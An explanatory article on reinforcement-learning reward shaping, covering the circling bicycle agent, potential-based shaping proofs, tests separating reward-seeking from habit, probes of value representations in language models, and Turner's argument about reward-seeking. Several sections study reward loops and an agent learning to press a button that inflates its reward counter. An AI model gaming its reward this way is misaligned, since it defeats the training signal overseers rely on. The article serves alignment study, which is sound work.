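# What an agent trained on shaping reward comes to value: the reward signal, the rewarded feature, or nothing beyond a habit

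## What is a shaping reward, and why can it make an agent go in circles?

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error rather than by showing them the right moves. The designer defines a number, the reward, that is high when things go well and low when they go badly. A training procedure then changes the machine so that whatever it did before a high reward becomes more likely. Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and an untrained machine may almost never reach it. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for progress along the way, which researchers call shaping rewards.

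Shaping came from animal training. *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who compared the trainer to a sculptor working clay into a statue. The animal first masters a rough version of the task, then versions closer to the full task. In one of the oldest machine examples, two researchers used a series of such approximations to train a simulated robot hand to press a key.

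A well-known failure of shaping is the reward loop, in which the agent repeats a cycle of behaviour that keeps collecting the extra reward and never completes the task. The behaviour is easy to see, but it is harder to tell what the agent values. It may be pursuing the reward number, or whatever in the world triggers that number, such as getting nearer to a goal. Or it may have no aim, only a habit left by training that runs whenever the situation sets it off. As long as nothing around them changes, all three kinds of agent can behave in the same way.

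### Agents, rewards and returns

An *agent* is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, and those surroundings are its *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (for a bicycle, its position, speed and lean), the agent takes an *action* (such as a push on the handlebars), and the environment moves to a new state. The training procedure then receives the reward for that step. The agent's *policy* is the rule that alone determines what it does given what it observes. A policy can be a table with one entry per state or a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. If the designer switches learning off, later rewards don't change the policy.

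The word "reward" can refer to two things. The *reward signal* is the number that the training procedure receives. The *rewarded feature* is the state or event in the world that triggers the number, such as a drop in a bicycle's distance to a goal. Someone could change either the bicycle's distance or the number in the computer without changing the other. Designers tend to speak of "the reward for getting closer", which doesn't distinguish between the two.

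Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, gives the usual mathematical frame, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a function that assigns a reward to each move, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards with these weights:

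R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is near 1, small changes in it make a large difference to how much the distant future counts. Ten extra steps of delay cut a reward's weight to about 0.35 of its previous value at γ = 0.9, but only to about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 per step forever, which would add up to infinity without discounting, has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

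The value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy, and a *value function* is a learned estimate of it. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state. People in the field often express this by saying that the agent's goal is to maximise its return. That is harmless as a definition of good performance, but the claim that a trained agent actually has this goal is a hypothesis that may be false.

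### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the expected return from each action in each state and updates those estimates as rewards arrive.

In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), an article for a Danish physics magazine, Randløv (1998) described how an agent learned to balance a bicycle. The agent received five numbers: the lean of the bicycle, its first and second rates of change, the angle of the handlebars and the speed at which they were turning. It chose how hard to twist the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only feedback was a punishment for falling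 over. In one run, none of the first 151 rides went further than seven metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it learned to balance, and Randløv stopped the training once it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

A beginner falls over often, so it gets plenty of feedback about falling. But an agent that wobbles at random will hardly ever reach a distant goal, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their agent for riding towards it. In a passage that Behboudian and colleagues quote, Randløv and Alstrøm report that their first version of this reward had no matching penalty for riding away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function", they explained.

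The rider gets nearer to the goal for part of each lap and further away for the rest, unless the circle is centred on the goal. It was rewarded for getting nearer and not penalised for moving away, so every lap added to its total reward. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes the general case, in which an agent can gain reward by returning repeatedly to a region if the designer rewards it for arriving and does not penalise it for leaving. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball can get more reward from touching it repeatedly than from scoring.

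The learning algorithm had worked correctly, finding behaviour that scored well by the only measure it had. But the circling doesn't show what the agent valued. In the magazine article, Randløv says that an agent that runs a factory machine and keeps the temperature down is indifferent to temperature in itself. Temperature matters to it only because very high readings have brought punishment before. If the same were true of the bicycle agent, it would have cared about the reward signal and not about getting nearer to the goal. Randløv made the remark about the factory agent in passing, to explain how such learners work, and gave no test that would distinguish this view from the alternatives.

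### A ring with one exit

In a smaller example, a rider goes round a ring of four positions, whose distances from a goal are 1, 2, 3 and 2. It always passes them in that order and then returns to the position at distance 1, the only place where it can leave the ring and ride to the goal. As with the bicycle, each move nearer to the goal earns a reward of 1 and each move away earns 0. Reaching the goal earns an additional 10 and ends the episode, which is one complete run from start to finish.

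When the rider stands at the exit, leaving is worth 11: 1 for the approach and 10 for the arrival. If it stays on the ring, it makes two moves away and then two moves nearer, so its rewards run 0, 0, 1, 1 and repeat. The first lap is worth γ² + γ³. Each later lap is worth γ⁴ times the one before it, because it comes four steps later. Adding up all the laps gives

(γ² + γ³) / (1 − γ⁴) = γ² / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ²)).

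At γ = 0.9 this comes to 4.5, and the best policy is to leave. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 49.5, and the best policy is to circle forever. The two policies have equal value when γ is about 0.957.

Raising the arrival bonus to 50 would fix the problem at γ = 0.99, but not at every discount factor. Circling the ring gives half a unit of reward per step on average, without limit, so at γ = 0.999 it is worth about 500 and the designer has to raise the bonus again. A penalty for wasting time may not help either. In Klassen's example, an agent moves along a row of four positions. Every ordinary move loses 1, and the last step, into the goal, gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, a step forward nets 2 while a step back still loses 1. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring positions now gains 1 per round trip. Without discounting, enough round trips will add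 up to more than any reward for reaching the goal.

### Paying for progress without creating a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards are safe. Their recipe gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. For a move from state s to state s′ the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

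F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The reason is that the payments cancel when one adds them up along a route. Over N steps, with the proper discounts, they come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these cancel and only the two end terms remain. If the run goes on forever, γᴺ approaches 0, and so does the first term. If the run ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is 0. Either way, the shaping adds −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does afterwards.

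If the potential on the ring is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards for each move are as follows.

| Move | Distance | Approach-only payment | Potential-based payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move away | 1 to 2 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Second move away | 2 to 3 | 0 | −0.7 |
| First move nearer | 3 to 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Second move nearer | 2 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Leaving for the goal | 1 to 0 | 1 (and 10 for arrival) | 1 (and 10 for arrival) |

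The rider at the exit starts from a potential of −1, so shaping adds exactly 1 to the value of either choice. Leaving is worth 11 and circling forever is worth 1, compared with 10 and 0 without shaping. The gap is unchanged, and this holds for any γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, the circling rider's net shaping reward for one lap is 0.8 before discounting. But the penalties come early in the lap and the rewards late, and the discounted total over all laps never exceeds 1. As γ approaches 1, the penalty for each move away approaches the full size of the reward for each move back. The first bicycle experiment lacked this penalty.

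Klassen gives another form of the proof that also covers environments with chance in them. Q(s, a) is the best return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. It equals the expected reward for the move plus γ times the best Q available in the next state. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the same equation for the shaped problem, with Q(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q(s, a). Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. The same shift holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

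No choice of potential changes which policy is best, so the designer can guess. For the ring, minus the distance is a mediocre guess, because it gives the same score to both positions at distance 2, although a rider on the way out needs three more moves to get back to the exit and a rider on the way in needs one. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state. The best action would then have an expected reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent could learn from the very next reward. In the grid experiments that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a square grid from corner to corner, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8. A natural estimate of the moves remaining is the number of squares to go divided by 0.8, and the potential is minus that.

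Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, the approach-only reward is harmless on the ring at γ = 0.9 but leads to a bad policy at γ = 0.99. Someone who has worked out the value of every loop can use a reward of the wrong form without harm, but designers mostly turn to shaping in environments where nobody has done that.

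The guarantee has conditions that people have overlooked. Grześ points out that the term γᴺΦ(s_N) vanishes only if the final state has potential 0. Suppose an agent can end its run in either of two states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, entering the first brings 1,000γ and entering the second brings 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent does better to enter the first, even though it gives no real reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run stops, even if it stops only because time is up, fixes this. On the ring, the goal is at distance 0, so the condition already holds there.

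People also often have advice that is hard to write as a score on states, such as "turning right here is good". One proposed method learned a potential from any such advice while the agent was training, and its inventors believed that it kept the guarantee. Behboudian and colleagues showed that it can change the optimal policy, and that once corrected it no longer speeds up learning, even when the advice is good. Their alternative leaves the rewards unchanged. It pushes the agent's choices towards the advice early in training, then gradually reduces that push to zero.

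Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. Given the same experience, the two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. So a rider often rewarded for getting nearer the goal can behave just like one that never received such a reward. If we say the first rider likes getting nearer, we must say the same of the second or find an internal difference that their behaviour does not show. The proof covers learners that keep a separate estimate for each state and action, which large neural networks do not, but it is still a warning against inferring an agent's values directly from what it was rewarded for.

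### Three riders

After training on the ring with the approach-only reward and γ = 0.99, the rider circles. The designer then switches learning off. A counter still records the rewards, but they no longer change the policy. At least three different kinds of rider could be circling the ring.

The *signal rider* predicts how each course of action will change the reward counter and takes the one with the highest total. It circles because circling brings a total of 49.5, compared with 11 for the alternative.

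The *approach rider* predicts how its distance to the goal will change, and what it pursues is the event of getting nearer. It has no interest in the counter. Leaving would give it one more approach and then no more, while the ring supplies two per lap for ever. (A rider that wanted to *be* at the goal would leave at the first opportunity, so the exact description of the end matters.)

The *habit rider* responds to each place on the ring with the turn that training strengthened there, without predicting anything. That turn takes the rider to the next place.

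An observer could not tell which rider is which by watching them circle, no matter how long. To find out, someone has to change the situation in a way that affects one rider's reasons for circling and not another's. Suppose the riders can also stop, steer off the ring and press a button. Three changes are useful.

In test (a), approaches stop earning reward, standing still at distance 3 starts earning 1 per step, and the rider learns of the change. In test (b), someone moves the marker that shows where the goal is. In test (c), the rider finds a button and learns that each press adds 5 to the reward counter and does nothing else.

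| Test, with learning off | Signal rider | Approach rider | Habit rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) It learns that a different action now pays | Switches to the new action | Keeps circling | Keeps circling |
| (b) The goal marker moves | Changes course only if it believes that the payments have moved too | Changes course to get nearer to the new place | Makes the same turns as before |
| (c) A control that raises the reward counter is on offer | Stops and uses it | Ignores it | Ignores it |

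Test (a) separates the signal rider from the other two. Standing still forever is worth 100 at this discount and circling is now worth nothing, so the signal rider has good reason to stop circling. The approach rider can understand the change in rewards and still keep circling, because each lap contains as many approaches as before. The habit rider keeps circling because it doesn't use predictions of reward to steer.

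Test (b) separates the approach rider from the habit rider only if the marker's new place is chosen carefully. If the marker moves to the far side of the ring, the distances run 3, 2, 1, 2, a lap still contains two approaches, and the approach rider has no reason to change its behaviour. The centre of the ring is a better place, because every position on the ring is then equally far from the goal and circling never brings the rider nearer. The approach rider should leave its track and weave in and out to collect approaches, while the habit rider goes round as before. If the sight of the marker is one of the cues for the habit, moving it may also upset the habit rider's steering, but the upset steering will show no tendency to bring the rider nearer to the new place.

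In test (b), the signal rider will ride like the approach rider if it thinks the rewards now depend on the new place, and will stay on the ring if it thinks they still depend on the old one. If an experimenter moved the marker and the rewards together and the rider followed, that would rule out habit, but it would not show whether the rider was a signal rider or an approach rider.

Test (c) is stricter than test (a), although the same rider responds to both. In test (a), the new reward still depends on something the rider does on the track, so a rider that aimed at whatever its designers currently reward, as a guide to what they want done, would also switch. In test (c), the button gives only the number. A rider that changes course in test (a) but leaves the button alone is not seeking the number for its own sake.

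All of this assumes that learning is off. If it stays on, the habit rider may stop at distance 3 by accident, receive a reward, and become a little more likely to stop there again. After enough accidents it will stand still as reliably as the signal rider does. Every rider would change its behaviour after practice with the new rewards, so only a change on the first occasion, before any reward has strengthened the new action, can tell the riders apart. Psychologists use the same reasoning to test whether a rat presses a lever for the food or out of habit.

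The signal rider must also be able to detect the change. If it can't, it will go on predicting 49.5 for the ring and keep circling, which will look just like habit. So the experimenter has to inform the rider by some means other than training. This could be a display of the counter that the rider can see, a memory of how much reward recent moves have brought, or, for a system that understands language, a plain statement. Each method could lead the experimenter to misread the result in a different way. For example, a rider that was often rewarded in training for acting on such announcements could have acquired a habit of doing what announcements suggest. The safest version of the test uses a kind of news that played no part in training.

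Some agents cannot be tested this way. Randløv's balancing agent received five numbers about lean and handlebars at each step, but not the reward. With learning off, a policy with those inputs cannot detect a change in reward, so it would behave the same before and after the change in test (a). The result would not distinguish an agent with no interest in reward from one that could not find out where the reward had moved.

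## What does the reward number do during training?

Like most reinforcement learners, Randløv's balancing agent did not receive its own reward as an input. The training procedure uses the reward to change the agent, and the lasting effect depends on the algorithm. In some agents, the reward has only set the size of past changes to the policy. Others store a prediction of the reward, and a few search for high predicted reward every time they act. Any of these agents could end up circling the ring.

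### Reward as the size of an update

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy gives each action a probability, and the agent draws its action at random with those probabilities. The training procedure then makes the action more or less likely, depending on the reward that follows. In the simplest method, REINFORCE, the update is

θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) for the probability the policy gave action a in state s, and G for the return that followed. Moving θ in the direction of the gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), makes that action more likely. The step size α is a small constant. The reward appears only in G, which multiplies the gradient and so determines how far θ moves.

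Suppose the rider stands at the exit of the ring with γ = 0.99 and chooses once, for the whole run, whether to circle or leave. Its policy is a single number, the log-odds of circling, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of circling. Training starts at p = 0.5, where the log-odds are 0, and uses a step size of 0.01. If the rider circles, the return is 49.5 and the gradient is 1 − p = 0.5, so the log-odds rise by 0.01 × 49.5 × 0.5 = 0.2475 and p rises to about 0.56. If the rider leaves, the return is 11 and the gradient is −0.5, so the log-odds fall by 0.055 and p falls to about 0.49.

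Either way, the update reinforces what the rider just did, but the update from circling is 4.5 times as large, so over many runs the policy comes to favor circling. After one run of circling, the policy consists of a single number, 0.2475. A return of 99 with half the step size would have produced the same number. The policy does not record the return of 49.5 or the approaches that earned it.

A policy with billions of adjustable numbers can contain much more. The same rule strengthens whatever inside the network led to the action, which could include a prediction of distance or even of reward. The rule does not determine which of these the network will contain.

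*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a more stable method that has become standard. It limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. With the paper's preferred setting, the procedure gains nothing by raising an action's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. For a rider at 0.5, that threshold would be 0.6 until new experience is collected. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO with this limit scored 0.82 on average, on a scale where an untrained random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Without the limit it scored −0.39, largely because it did very badly on one task. Both versions used the same rewards and differed only in how they turned those rewards into updates.

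### Reward as a stored prediction

Sarsa, the algorithm that Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle, works differently. It keeps its estimates of return in a table, with an entry Q(s, a) for each action in each state. When the agent receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and picks its next action a′, the procedure corrects the entry for the move it has just made:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

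The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. It is the difference between the old prediction and the reward that arrived plus the prediction for everything after it. Q-learning, a similar method, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest entry for s′, so it estimates the value of the best continuation even while the agent tries other actions. The λ in Sarsa(λ) controls how much of each error the procedure passes back to earlier moves.

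Suppose the rider starts with every entry at zero and a step size of 0.1. The first time it moves from distance 3 to distance 2, it receives 1 and the entry for that move rises to 0.1. On the next lap, the move out to distance 3 still earns nothing, but it leads to a position whose entry is now 0.1, so the entry for the move out rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099. The prediction spreads backwards round the ring this way, reaching moves that never earned a reward. With enough practice at both choices, the entries at the exit approach 49.5 for circling and 11 for leaving.

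This rider holds more information about reward than the policy-gradient rider does, since its table entries are forecasts of reward. But when it acts, it only checks which entry is larger. The table doesn't record why circling scores 49.5, so the rider cannot work out how that figure would change if approaches were no longer rewarded. If the designer stops rewarding approaches and switches learning off, the entries stay at 49.5 and 11 and the rider keeps circling.

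The rider would keep circling for a long time even with learning on. Each entry is updated from the next one, which is just as out of date, so only the 1% discount lowers the predictions. With a step size of 0.1 and errors not passed back to earlier entries, a rider that always chooses the action with the higher entry would need nearly 1,500 unrewarded laps before its forecast for circling fell below 11. An experimenter who watched the first thousand laps might conclude that the rider liked getting nearer for its own sake, when its forecasts were just slow to change.

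### Different rewards, identical learning

Wiewiora's equivalence can be proved in a few lines from the Q-learning update rule. Two agents learn by Q-learning from the same sequence of moves. The shaped agent starts with Q-values Q₀(s, a) and receives potential-based shaping rewards of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of its ordinary rewards. The unshaped agent receives only the ordinary rewards but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

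Suppose that up to some point the procedure has changed both tables by the same amounts, as is trivially true at the start, and write Δ(s, a) for the total change to an entry so far. On the next move the shaped rider's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a),

and the unshaped rider's is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

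Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′ available in s′, so it comes out of the maximum over those actions as γΦ(s′), and the two errors are equal. The next change is therefore the same in both tables, as is every later one.

If the potential on the ring is minus the distance to the goal, and the only ordinary reward is the 10 for arriving, the shaped rider receives 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02 when it first moves from distance 3 to distance 2. With a step size of 0.1, its entry rises from 0 to 0.102. The unshaped rider receives nothing for the same move, but its entry starts at −3 and the best entry in the next position is −2. Its error is therefore also 1.02, and its entry rises to −2.898, so the two entries still differ by 3.

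The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. A policy that depends only on the differences between those actions' values therefore behaves the same with either table. Wiewiora points out that almost all policies in use are like this, including those that always take the best action and those that add occasional random moves.

The proof requires a table of values and potential-based rewards. If both riders treat the goal as worth nothing further, the potential there must also be zero. The proof extends to Sarsa and to versions that pass errors back to earlier moves. Wiewiora left continuous states, such as the lean of a bicycle, for later research.

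This is why a log of past rewards is weak evidence about an agent's goals. Even after training, one table estimates the ordinary return and the other estimates that return minus Φ(s). Shaping rewards of another form, such as the approach-only reward, can still change what a rider learns to do.

### The critic, and what becomes of it

PPO is one of many actor-critic methods, which combine a policy (the actor) with a value function (the critic). The critic learns to predict the return from each state, V(s). The actor's update uses the *advantage* instead of the raw return. The advantage is how much better things went than the critic predicted.

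For the rider that circles half the time, an accurate critic predicts a return of (49.5 + 11) / 2 = 30.25 at the exit. Circling then has an advantage of 19.25 and leaving has an advantage of −19.25. Using these advantages changes the first update.

| What the rider does | Change in log-odds of circling, raw return | New probability | Change in log-odds of circling, advantage | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
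| Circles (return 49.5) | +0.2475 | 0.56 | +0.096 | 0.52 |
| Leaves (return 11) | −0.055 | 0.49 | +0.096 | 0.52 |

The average change is 0.096 with either method, so the critic only removes noise and does not alter what the rider learns on average. But it reverses the effect of a single run that ends in leaving. The rider collects a reward of 11, but the critic predicted more, so the procedure makes leaving less likely.

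Once the rider circles 99% of the time, the critic predicts about 49.1. Another run of circling then has an advantage of only 0.4 and shifts the log-odds by about 0.00004. The rewards keep arriving at the same rate but barely change the policy, so reward does not strengthen behaviour in proportion to its size.

The critic is often no longer needed after training. In the robot experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the actor and critic were separate networks with no shared parameters, so deleting the critic after training would not have changed the robot's behaviour. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) reports that most people who train language models with PPO deploy only the policy, and that they usually don't save or release the critic. The paper proposes keeping the critic to guide a search through possible continuations of a text. One training run can therefore yield two quite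 different agents. The policy alone makes choices without a separate forecast of return, while the policy combined with the critic searches for continuations with a high forecast.

A critic that is discarded after training may have learned a good deal. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) took a PPO agent trained on Crafter, a small survival game, changed one detail of a scene at a time and recorded how the critic's predictions changed. The study concludes that the critic had formed a model of the game world after long training. This is evidence about the critic, and the actor may or may not have learned the same things. If the two share layers of a network, some of the critic's knowledge can remain in the finished agent after the critic's output is removed.

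### Searching for predicted reward

In some agents, predicted reward does guide each choice. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which learned board games and Atari video games without knowing the rules. MuZero converts its past observations into an internal state. Given that state and a possible action, one part of the network predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. Another part predicts the value of that next state and suggests what to do from there. By chaining these predictions, MuZero can simulate a line of play many moves ahead.

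MuZero searches whenever it acts, simulating 800 lines per move in board games and 50 in Atari. The search concentrates on lines with high predicted reward and value, and MuZero favours the action that the search visited most. The training procedure uses the real reward as a target to make the predictions more accurate, but the search does not take it as an input. *TD-MPC2* (2023) presents a similar design for controlling robots. The agent samples many sequences of actions, scores each by adding its predicted rewards to a value for the final state, and repeatedly improves the sample. It then carries out the first action and plans again.

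These agents come closest to the signal rider but only partly resemble it. Suppose a MuZero-like rider has trained on the ring with the approach-only reward, and the designer then switches off both learning and the reward. Its reward predictor has learned to predict 1 for moves towards the goal and will keep doing so, so the search will keep choosing the ring, exactly as the approach rider would. Engineers call the predictor's output "reward" because they trained it to match the reward. In the frozen agent, it is a number computed from observations and actions, and approaches make it large. One can describe such a rider as pursuing reward or as pursuing approaches, and the architecture alone is not enough to determine which description is better.

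Planning doesn't explain all of a planner's behaviour, either. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) separates MuZero's "policy prior", the part of the network that suggests moves, from the behaviour policy, which adds search to the prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues tried the trained agent with a single simulation per move, which amounts to following the prior alone. It still played Atari well, and they suggest that the prior had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". More search improved play slightly in Atari, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and much more in Go. A MuZero rider that circled the ring might do so because of its search, or because its prior already suggested circling.

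The version of Dreamer in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) learns a model of its environment that includes a reward predictor. But it chooses its actions by sampling from an actor network "without lookahead planning", so it is not a planner of this type. Dreamer uses the model to train the actor. It imagines runs of up to 16 steps, and the predicted rewards in those runs weight the actor's updates by the REINFORCE rule.

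So the actor learns from forecasts of reward, even when the forecasts are wrong. Hafner and colleagues found that an untrained predictor could forecast large rewards at random, which delayed learning, so they made it predict zero at first. They also divide large returns by their typical spread, so if the designer doubled every reward on the ring, the actor's updates would settle back to the same size. A reward predictor is central to training, but a finished Dreamer agent, like the rider whose log-odds went up by 0.2475, acts from its policy alone.

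### With learning switched off

After training, a change in reward can affect an agent only by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, or by changing what it observes. If the weights are frozen and the observations carry no information about reward, the agent sees the same things as it would have without the change and computes the same action probabilities. This is also true of an agent with a memory, which holds only earlier observations and actions, or one that runs a search from the same information.

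Test (a) would reveal as little about any other agent in this position as it would about Randløv's balancing agent. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, concludes more generally from how reward works in training that trained agents do not optimise for reward.

In practice, an agent's input often includes information about reward. Many Atari games show the score on the screen that MuZero takes as input. Language models can read about rewards in their prompts, and Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) show in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* that the models can also use this information. They gave Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement-learning tasks as text, with the rewards included. The model had been trained only to predict the next token, or piece of text, but it solved the tasks without any change to its weights. The researchers found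 features inside the network that closely matched TD errors, and confirmed by altering those features that the model used them to compute its value estimates.

Freezing a language model's weights therefore doesn't stop it from learning. If the model changes its behaviour after seeing ten rewards in its prompt, it may have picked up a new tendency from those examples, much as a habit rider would with learning switched on. So here too, only the first choice after the news counts as evidence.

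### Where trained networks represent predicted reward

An agent that has lost its critic may still carry predictions of reward in its policy network. To look for them, researchers train a *probe*, a small predictor that takes the network's internal activity as its input. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) studies language models whose rewards come from a program that checks their answers. A light probe on the model's own internal states can estimate the reward it should expect on a prompt, and the authors use the probe in place of a separate critic. (Others have decoded plans from a network with no built-in planner, as *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2025.)

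Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, tried to find where this information is located. In several language models, they could predict whether the model would answer correctly from under 1% of the coordinates of a layer's internal state, which they call value neurons. In a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, they set the top 1% of coordinates to zero in four early layers, one layer at a time. Average accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, compared with 74.6% when they zeroed the same number of coordinates at random. Recall of facts barely changed in the one layer where they tested it.

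Removing anything that reasoning depends on would have the same effect, whatever its function, so the effect doesn't show that the model reasons by pursuing expected reward. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the coordinates they chose overlap with those whose activity is unusually large.

Finding such a signal does not even show that reward training produced it. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) probed robot policies and found a signal of likely success. It found signals of comparable strength in two vision models that had never controlled anything: DINOv2, which learned from images, and CLIP, which learned from images with captions. A robot close to finishing its task looks different from one that has just begun, and any network that represents the scene well will contain that difference.

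To learn what a prediction does, researchers have to alter it and watch the behaviour. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used 300 artificial conversations in which a model guessed at a hidden rule and received +1 or −1 for each attempt. They compared the internal activity of Qwen3-8B, a language model, just before and just after the point where a paragraph met the rule, and found a direction that tracks whether things are going well. The model backtracked less often on maths problems when they pushed its activity up along this direction, and questioned itself more when they pushed it down.

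Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The preferred word scored highest on this axis in 36.2% of trials, up from a near-chance 21%. But raising a word's score in the list of options did not make the model pick it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not the desirability of the word. A representation of expected success can thus affect behaviour without being what the model aims at.

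*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the circling rider. It tested three language models on crossing a five-by-five grid while seeing only the neighbouring squares. The models often went back and forth between the same moves, and the smallest did so in 81% of its runs. Yet a probe of their internal states could identify which move led to the shortest known route. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move and the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

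Pushing the internal state along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect on the choice. Luo and colleagues had more success with a different direction, derived from how the internal state changes when a square is blocked or free. With this correction, the smallest model reached the goal in 30% of runs instead of 14%, and the share of runs with loops fell from 85% to 64%. The value in this experiment was distance to the goal on the map seen so far, not a reward from the models' training. But the experiment still shows that an agent can loop while its network contains the information that another move would be better.

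## Does the way reward works show that agents do not seek it?

In a policy-gradient update, reward only scales a change to the policy. From this fact, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on an AI alignment forum, that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network, will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. If he is right, the rider that circles the ring probably does not value the reward signal in this way.

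Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather get the reward that normally comes from eating pizza without eating any than eat pizza and get no reward. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without an internal representation of reward.

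### From reinforcement to refusal

The argument begins with credit assignment, the part of learning that determines which earlier choices or computations a reward strengthens. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers a reward in the brain. Just before, they may have thought that the evening would be fun, or that the shop was close by. Credit assignment makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations, and neither is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would have strengthened that thought. Turner agrees that strengthening it enough times would produce someone who cares about reward itself.

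The conclusion also depends on what the learner is computing when the reward arrives. Turner imagines a robot whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. While it works, its network is processing information about trash, cans and its arm movements, so the presses strengthen rules such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". The robot could in principle start out connecting trash with reward, but in 2022 Turner asked why anyone should expect that more than it connecting trash with blue walls, if it happens to work in a blue room.

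Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It can predict that if it pressed the button itself, training would make it press again. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training never strengthened a decision that aimed at button presses. The robot also has a reason to refuse, because if it turned into a button-presser it would stop putting trash away, and that future is worse by its present values.

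The same reasoning applies to the approach rider with learning switched on. Suppose one press of the button would turn it into a rider that presses forever. If it discounts future approaches at γ = 0.99, circling is worth 49.5 approaches and pressing is worth none, so it refuses to press. Pressing would bring 5 units of reward per step, or 500 in total after discounting, but the approach rider does not count reward. With learning off, a press would not change its values, and it leaves the button alone only because pressing takes up time.

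A rider can refuse in this way only if it understands the button before pressing it. A Q-learning rider that sometimes moves at random will press it by accident. Suppose the button stands at the exit, a press leaves the rider where it is, and the table entry for pressing starts at 0 while the entry for circling is 49.5. With a step size of 0.1, the first press raises the entry for pressing to about 5.4. The 24th press raises it above 49.5, and from then on the rider presses whenever it isn't making a random move. Theorems guarantee this kind of result for learners that try every action in every state often enough.

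Turner replies that no agent in the real world explores so thoroughly, since one that tried everything would soon destroy itself. He advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing would do. This is sensible, but it means the conclusion depends on how the agent explores as well as on how reward updates the agent.

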